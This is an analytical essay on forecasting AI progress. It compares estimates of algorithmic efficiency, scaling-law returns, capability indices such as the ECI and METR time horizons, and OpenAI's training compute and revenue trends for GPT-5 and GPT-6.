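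Measured progress in training efficiency depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. An efficiency rate therefore needs a named reference algorithm, and a high rate against an old one doesn't mean that new models will improve on current ones.

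If compute keeps growing at the usual pace, the distinction hardly affects a forecast of effective compute, because the scale-dependent gains also continue at their usual rate. It matters more when compute growth slows. In the example, effective compute measured against the LSTM grows about 9.4× a year (5 × 1.87). Suppose budgets then stop rising and compute grows only 1.4× a year from cheaper hardware. A forecaster who treats efficiency as an independent trend would predict growth of 2.6× a year (1.4 × 1.87). But the Transformer's advantage would now grow only 1.14× a year, so effective compute would actually grow 1.6× a year (1.4 × 1.14).

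How far this problem affects the estimate by Ho and colleagues is disputed. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their dataset includes models of many sizes from the same years, so the fit could in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. If later models trained with the same compute were no better, the fit should show no progress. The commenter concedes that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. The formula also gives every design the same exponents, so it cannot represent a Transformer that scales better than an LSTM. Some of that advantage is probably counted in the estimated yearly rate of progress.

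### Weak points of the extrapolation

The largest LSTMs in these experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating", and adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter (only 0.0065), the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even though they held the curve to the error it gives at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that anchor, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure. The share due to scale-dependent changes was close to 90% in both versions, so that finding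 looks more robust than the total.

Poor tuning could also have produced some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. Their Transformer exponent agrees with published work, but they found very little published on how to scale LSTMs, and researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Evidence from other fields is mixed. A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but several other studies report that changing the architecture or optimiser makes little difference to the exponent.

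The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023 and leave out post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so gains from scale alone can't explain the improvement. It thinks better data is the more likely cause.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested that possibility at small scale. They took one published training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and combined the recipes with datasets from different years. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One of the latest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected from the whole web. Most of the improvement came from the data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

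Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which its advantage grows with compute. One puts it at 7× with 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× with only 10²⁰. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better in larger models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success, but there is no conclusive evidence yet. Data filtering, by contrast, may help less as compute grows. One study Forethought cites finds that filtering helps small runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

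### Would efficiency slow if compute did?

If most past efficiency gains needed growing compute, a shortage of chips or money would slow further gains, as it would under Wright's law. An earlier review by researchers at the University of Chicago also suggested that gains depend on compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post one of them wrote for Epoch AI, says the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

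Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large training runs and illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model:

$$\text{capabilities} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capabilities stay at $T^2$ until someone adds compute, however good the algorithms become.

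But they also offer a different explanation of the evidence. Developers may have found methods that help at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ways to improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. On this view, the record reflects what researchers chose to look for, so we can't infer from it how fast efficiency would grow if they looked for something else.

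Forethought adds that more compute also makes good methods easier to find. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but with little compute, differences in settings could hide the advantage. Larger runs may also open up methods that nobody can usefully test today, so future progress could be faster than the past rate suggests.

Some regulatory proposals would cap the size of training runs and also ban research into better algorithms, because their designers expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall requires larger runs, the cap alone would work better than the designers expect, while letting compute grow and holding back algorithms would work worse.

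### Retraining GPT-2

Public reproductions of GPT-2 with modern methods provide a check that does not rely on extrapolating from tiny models. OpenAI trained the original in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. Seven years later, a model trained with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an openly published training program, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, about 600 times less.

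In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how that factor might break down:

| Source | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.3× |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.3× |
| All together | 600× | 2.5× |

Byrnes calls this a quick plausibility check and says he has never trained a language model. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The breakdown is still useful because the parts will progress differently. Optimisations make better use of a given chip, for example by keeping it busy more of the time, but their gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Data can matter a great deal on tests of knowledge and much less for predicting ordinary text. Most people mean learning algorithms when they talk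 about algorithmic progress. Byrnes thinks these, excluding the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 1.3× a year.

Since 2024, participants in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s, to a fixed error on a fixed dataset. This contest is better documented, because each record comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record. Almost all of the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, and better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1× in total. The starting program was already well optimised, so this result is weak evidence about earlier years.

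Gundlach extends the comparison back to GPT-2 and estimates that efficiency improved 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held fixed, or roughly 30× in total. Including better data and better use of data raises the total to around 300×, or 2.2× a year. Much of this additional gain may come from repeating data less, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset ten times or more, while a modern developer would use fresh text. Gundlach guesses that higher-quality data accounts for only 2× to 4×.

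His speedrun rate of 1.6× a year is about the same as the rate the retraining experiments imply for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the match is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates cover different periods. The experiments cover 2012 to 2023 and include the arrival of the Transformer, which came before GPT-2. For the years both cover, 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some inventions and that some speedrun tricks work only for this contest. Forethought and Gundlach also get different doubling times from the same 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, taken from an earlier version of the experiments, because they spread it over different periods. Forethought uses 2017 to 2025 and gets about 13 months, while Gundlach uses 2012 to 2023 and gets about 18.

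The speedruns are also relevant to directed technical change, because contestants were trying to improve small models of a fixed size. Their steady progress counts against the idea that efficiency would stop improving without more compute. But progress was slower, at 1.6× a year, than the 2.1× to 2.8× estimated for larger models, and contestants could borrow ideas from laboratories that were scaling up. The gains were about as large when others applied the same methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so most of these improvements do not seem to depend strongly on scale.

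### How much the choice of rate matters

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year for three years, a factor of 125. Published efficiency rates then give very different totals for effective compute:

| Efficiency growth per year | What the rate describes | Efficiency after three years | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Learning algorithms alone since 2018, a rough guess by Byrnes | 2.2× | 275× |
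| 2.8× | Compute for a fixed error in text prediction, fitted to published results | 22× | 2,800× |
| 6× | Compute for a fixed benchmark capability, among the most capable models | 216× | 27,000× |
| 60× | Least compute to match a capability already reached, from MIRI | 216,000× | 27 million× |

The largest total is about 100,000 times the smallest, but the four rates measure different things. The lowest rate, for example, leaves out data and post-training.

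Every row also multiplies efficiency by compute as if the two were independent. If compute grew only 1.4× a year, the second row would combine a 2.7× gain in compute with the same 22× gain in efficiency, for a total of about 60×. The retraining experiments suggest that much of the 22× gain would not occur with compute growing that slowly.

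## Whether growth in compute and efficiency predicts what models can do

Even with an exact figure for a company's effective compute in 2029, a forecaster would still have to estimate what a model trained with it could do. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. To get from that error to useful abilities, forecasters rely on how test scores have changed as compute grew.

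### What a scaling law predicts

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, works through the figures in the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous. OpenAI's formula relating error $L$ to compute $C$ was $L = kC^{-0.05}$, with no irreducible part, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Starting from an error of 6, three tenfold increases bring it to 5.35, 4.77 and 4.25, and each cut is smaller than the last because it applies to a smaller number. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, which is just over five years of growth if effective compute grows 14× a year. Ord adds that the later Chinchilla results look worse, since each further reduction takes more compute than the 2020 formula implies. An irreducible part of the error would have that effect.

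Developers fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to predict the error of a large one before paying for it. But the error is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and a single skill affects few of them, so a model can gain a skill with no visible change in the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on multiplying two numbers correctly, and a model goes from guessing these tokens to always getting them right. Even if the error on each of these tokens fell by 5 units, the average would fall by only 0.0005.

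Compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase reduces error by 19%. Ord recalls that GPT-3's text was clearly better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts the smaller model lacked, which nobody could have predicted from the 19% figure.

A single test score is also hard to forecast, because scores tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows. Ho and colleagues note that prediction is especially difficult before the steep part begins, when every model so far has scored close to zero. Their index partly avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale, so that some test is always in its steep part. Among models that share the same methods, the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 units for every tenfold increase. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 1.05 units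 above GPT-4. This linear relationship is the main quantitative support for the idea that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain in ability.

### GPT-4.5 and the pre-training trend

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came close to testing the effect of more pre-training alone on a frontier model. OpenAI trained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and gave it no reasoning training. Many users found it disappointing, and it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much to use.

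In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 had fallen below the trend. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Assuming that methods barely changed in that time, tmychow fitted a line through their benchmark scores to predict what a model with GPT-4.5's compute should achieve. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that line. On this account, it disappointed people because they compared it with the models OpenAI had released since GPT-4, and those had improved by other means.

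The check has weaknesses. It extrapolates the line beyond its data, because GPT-4.5 used over six times as much compute as the largest Llama model. Meta made the two smallest models partly by distillation from larger ones, which probably flattens the line and makes it easier to exceed. A commenter on the post also points out that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on these tests, and that outsiders can't measure its effect separately without access to the base models.

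In a second check, using Ho and colleagues' scores, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4, and ten times the compute accounts for about 0.39 of that. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to efficiency gains of only about 1.4× a year over the two years between the models, or 2.4× if compute raises scores by the smaller amount estimated from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues estimate gains of 6× a year for frontier models. GPT-4.5 therefore scored about as expected from its raw compute, but well below what its effective compute would predict at that rate. The two checks disagree on this point, since tmychow reports that counting efficiency gains of 4× a year makes little difference to the result of the first. A likely reason for the shortfall is that much of the recent gain in measured efficiency came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have.

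### Capability scores speed up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's published trend for frontier training compute has no break over this period, with growth of 5× a year since 2020.

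Converted to this scale, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, so compute growth of 5× a year should add a little over 6 points a year. That roughly equals the non-reasoning trend and is less than half of the later one. The conversion is rough, but growth in compute did not predict that the pace of improvement would more than double.

The match with the earlier trend is partly a coincidence, because the most capable models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. A forecast of the largest training run may therefore not describe the model that leads the index. According to tmychow, models such as GPT-4o matched or beat GPT-4 in mid-2024 while being four to eight times smaller. Grok 4, despite its record training run, scored 146.9 on the index, slightly below the 147.1 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April 2025. GPT-5 then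 reached 150, probably with much less compute, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training.

Reasoning models also use extra compute that barely shows up in the training series. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning used to train the first reasoning models raised total training compute by about 1%. It taught them to make good use of a much longer chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In one example, the chain was about 30 times as long. Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' gain to this extra inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. Capability scores include the benefit of longer reasoning but don't account for the extra compute it uses.

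More inference compute is only part of the explanation, because the base models could not have made much use of such a long chain of thought. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Someone who accepts that description can keep the effective-compute framework by recording the change as a sudden gain in efficiency. But neither the framework nor a smooth efficiency trend would have predicted that gain.

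Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model, so the timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Ho and colleagues found the same month with an automatic search for a break in the trend. When they ran that search on artificial data containing no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time, so this test alone doesn't make the break or its date certain.

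Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress on the first three sped up. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for non-reasoning models and a higher one for reasoning models that rises two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress in law, management or writing may not have accelerated nearly as much.

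*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, argues that the spacing of the ECI scale depends on modelling assumptions. Equal gains in score may therefore not be equal gains in capability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. People also choose and build benchmarks with current models in mind, which could produce the acceleration seen in both the ECI and METR's series. If so, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

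### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's measure has more natural units. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits an S-curve to their success rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted constant $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent works. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of roughly two hours, always succeeded at about a third of two-hour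 tasks and always failed at another third.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 (17× a year), 131 days since 2023 (7× a year), and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 (3.6× a year). The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date here too. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest of these rates is slightly too high. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, estimates growth at about 10× a year.

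The series has since become hard to continue because the best models now complete most of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Even below that limit, single tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was 12 hours. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowers it to about 7 hours, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of research-engineering problems. Doing better on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. If the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours, because perfect scores on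 easy tasks make the fitted S-curve steeper. The human times used to measure task length are also noisy. METR estimates that four in five timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in the set are therefore probably shorter than they look, and correcting for that might lower the top horizons by around 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%.

Errors of this size are tolerable when forecasting the date of a milestone, because a horizon that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, about three months at the recent rate. A larger problem is that the measured horizons may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, and the people it times have no prior knowledge of the project, which METR compares to being a new hire or a freelancer. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much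 worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons.

### Whether the recent gains can be repeated

Ord accepts that progress has been fast and that scaling laws are smooth, but he objects to their slope. Halving the error takes a million times the compute, which he calls "poor but predictable scaling". He argues that better algorithms divide the compute needed by some factor but leave the slope unchanged. (Transformers were an exception in the retraining experiments, with a better exponent than LSTMs.) He thinks developers could accept such poor returns because they started with so much room to increase spending.

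The argument is stronger for reasoning models. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

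Reinforcement learning was a bargain all the same, because developers began with so little of it. The arithmetic changes as it catches up with pre-training:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, with pre-training as 1 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

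Each row represents ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, and Ord estimates that each tenfold increase brings the same improvement. The early increases add almost nothing to the total cost of training, but the later ones multiply it. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord guesses that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which no company could pay for. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

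Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but disputes how much this will slow progress. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on an unlabelled scale. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published study at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, so there was probably room for improvement.

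Once a model has reached a given level of performance through longer reasoning, the cost of matching it also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that such costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. This is good evidence against the claim that the burden on users will last, but weaker evidence about the pace of the frontier, because it describes catch-up progress and a company trying to exceed the best existing model can't wait for the price to fall.

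Ord also points to a METR chart of performance against cost. A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, whereas each AI agent in the chart eventually stops improving however much its operator spends. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that rising cost is not a warning sign by itself. If a model uses eight times the compute on a task eight times as long, it still costs the same share of a human wage. Gains run out only if they depend on raising that share, because eventually the person becomes cheaper. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a constant share, with each new model improving steadily up to longer tasks before levelling off. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so this remains a conjecture. A commenter suggests testing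 it by comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double.

People may still pay for expensive queries if the results are valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* describes a hypothetical $100,000 query that solves an open research problem on which a $100 query makes no progress. Ord acknowledges that financial returns might grow faster than technical scores.

The index's growth did not slow in the year after Ord's essay. The record rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set it. This is evidence against a near-term reading of his argument, though he had allowed for one more jump from reinforcement learning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, he expected an appreciable slowdown only from 2027. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning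 makes up a sizable part of compute spending. The scores also don't measure how much the gains cost. Developers may have kept the pace by finding better methods, as Epoch AI expects, or by paying for the expensive options in the table.

### Extending the scores instead of the inputs

Because compute and efficiency predict abilities only loosely, a forecaster might instead extrapolate from past measurements of what models can do. Those measurements include the effects of better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, even if no one has measured each effect separately.

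Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to frontier scores up to the start of September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst moment for the cutoff, just before reasoning models appeared. The line slightly underestimated scores over the following year. The miss looks larger between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, when the score rose 0.84 units. Growth at the rate before the break, 0.35 units a year, would have added 0.40. A forecaster who instead multiplied compute growth of 5× a year by efficiency growth of 3×, and converted the result to score units using Ho and colleagues' value for compute, would have predicted 0.51. The forecast from inputs is slightly closer, but both are much too low, and a single comparison across an unusual year isn't enough to show which approach is better.

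Epoch AI's study of acceleration tested output series more broadly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The pair of straight lines did best on the three measures that sped up. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the test doesn't determine the growth rate even over the short range it covers. The best forecast also depends on a distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models that nobody would have drawn in early 2024. The study did not include forecasts from compute, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

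For forecasts of about a year, a series of capability scores seems the better starting point, because it avoids an uncertain conversion from compute to capability and reflects new methods soon after they appear. It is weaker over longer periods because it contains no information about causes. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation would fail if compute growth slowed or if AI began to speed up research, and a forecaster watching only the scores would learn of either change after it had happened.

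A correct forecast of a model's score may not show what the model is good for. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

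## How well the trends predicted individual companies

Trends in compute and efficiency are averages over many developers, but investors, regulators and competitors often want to forecast what one company will do. A company can depart from the average because it finds a more efficient training method, runs short of chips or has to respond to a competitor. All three probably happened to OpenAI before it released GPT-5.

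### GPT-5 and the hundredfold pattern

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute by roughly 100× with each whole-numbered GPT model. (Epoch AI now estimates that the last two increases were closer to 70×.) *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts the compute this implied for GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The industry trend implied about the same amount. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5× a year over the 29 months before GPT-5's release in August 2025 multiplies that by 49, to about 10²⁷.

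GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 used about 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, so both forecasts were too high by a factor of about five or more. OpenAI has not confirmed a figure for either model, but the forecasts would still be too high if the estimates were off by a factor of two.

Epoch AI's explanation starts with a change in the relative value of pre-training and post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would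 have needed $200 million of pre-training needs only $20 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many trial runs, each run is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good training tasks take time to prepare. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5, so a forecast based on version numbers also depended on which model OpenAI would decide to give that name.

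OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. A forecaster could have predicted this shortage, because multiplying training compute by 100 in 29 months requires growth of 6.7× a year, and OpenAI's total computing power was growing about 4× a year. The pattern could continue only if a single training run took an ever larger share of the company's chips.

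Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. The forecast failed for the compute used in the final training run, which is what most published series track.

Other leading companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. At 5× a year, the industry's largest training run would have grown 56-fold in that time. The largest runs roughly followed this trend, but the companies with the best models were mostly not the ones training them.

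### What is known about GPT-6

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. They could not keep this up for much more than a year, because reasoning training would by then take up a large part of the whole budget. Further gains would then require larger total budgets, and OpenAI was about to have many more chips. Epoch AI cautioned that a shortage of good training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent the increase, and that any return to the old growth rate might not last long.

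OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute from the number of parameters and tokens.

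The number of chips allows a rough estimate of Astra's training compute. A Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in such estimates. If 100,000 of these chips ran for two to five months at 30% to 40% of peak speed, training Astra took between 4×10²⁶ and 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. The length of the run and the percentage of peak speed are guesses, and training in a shorter number format could raise the total.

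| Basis of the forecast | Training compute for GPT-6 |
|---|---|
| More than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted | over 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4, Aschenbrenner's rate | 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5× a year from GPT-4, the recent frontier rate | 5.6×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 100× for each generation from GPT-4 | 2×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Rough estimate from the number of chips | 4×10²⁶ to 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP |

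Epoch AI's prediction looks correct, if OpenAI is referring to FLOP when it describes its largest run. It was not a demanding prediction, since OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 alone. It is less clear whether GPT-6 returned to the trend. Aschenbrenner's rate gives a figure near the top of the range, the frontier rate gives one at least four times too high, and the hundredfold pattern is off by a factor of more than 100. You also forecast that nobody would complete a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, but the range is too wide to show whether that was right.

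### OpenAI's capacity and revenue

OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown much more regularly than the computing power used in its training runs. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the electrical power of its data centres at the end of three successive years, and its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these power figures into H100-equivalents, based on the chips OpenAI probably had.

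| End of | Capacity | H100-equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | about $12,000 |

Capacity and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth.

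How closely OpenAI's revenue matched its compute depends on whether compute is measured in gigawatts or H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year while its power capacity grew around 3×. Revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40% in two years, so a forecast based on computing power would have overestimated revenue. The argument that compute drives revenue gives no reason to prefer gigawatts as the measure.

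Three points also give only two growth rates, in years when nearly everything about OpenAI was growing fast. ChatGPT's success is an obvious common cause of the growth in revenue and computing capacity, because it brought in paying customers and investors willing to fund data centres. Revenue can also drive capacity, and Friar herself describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. She also says companies must commit to capacity years in advance, so the 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 partly reflect what OpenAI had earlier expected to sell. A close match between capacity and revenue could simply mean that OpenAI's managers had forecast demand well.

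Friar's claim is most plausible if it means that computing power sets an upper limit on revenue. A company can't sell answers it lacks the chips to compute, and if it is turning customers away, more chips will bring in more money. More chips would not have that effect once supply exceeded demand, and she says capacity has at times been ahead of usage.

Anthropic provides a second case. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when its annualised revenue was $9 billion, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt. That is well below OpenAI's figure. Three months later its revenue had reached $30 billion. If revenue had tracked compute, Anthropic would have needed about 4.7 gigawatts by then, far more than it could plausibly have added in a quarter. Its compute spending reportedly doubled in the following quarter, and it agreed to rent a whole data centre from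 xAI. In this case revenue rose first and compute followed. (Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers, so its existing capacity may have limited it less than the total suggests.)

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites some outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. At $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt, that would mean $50 billion to $60 billion.

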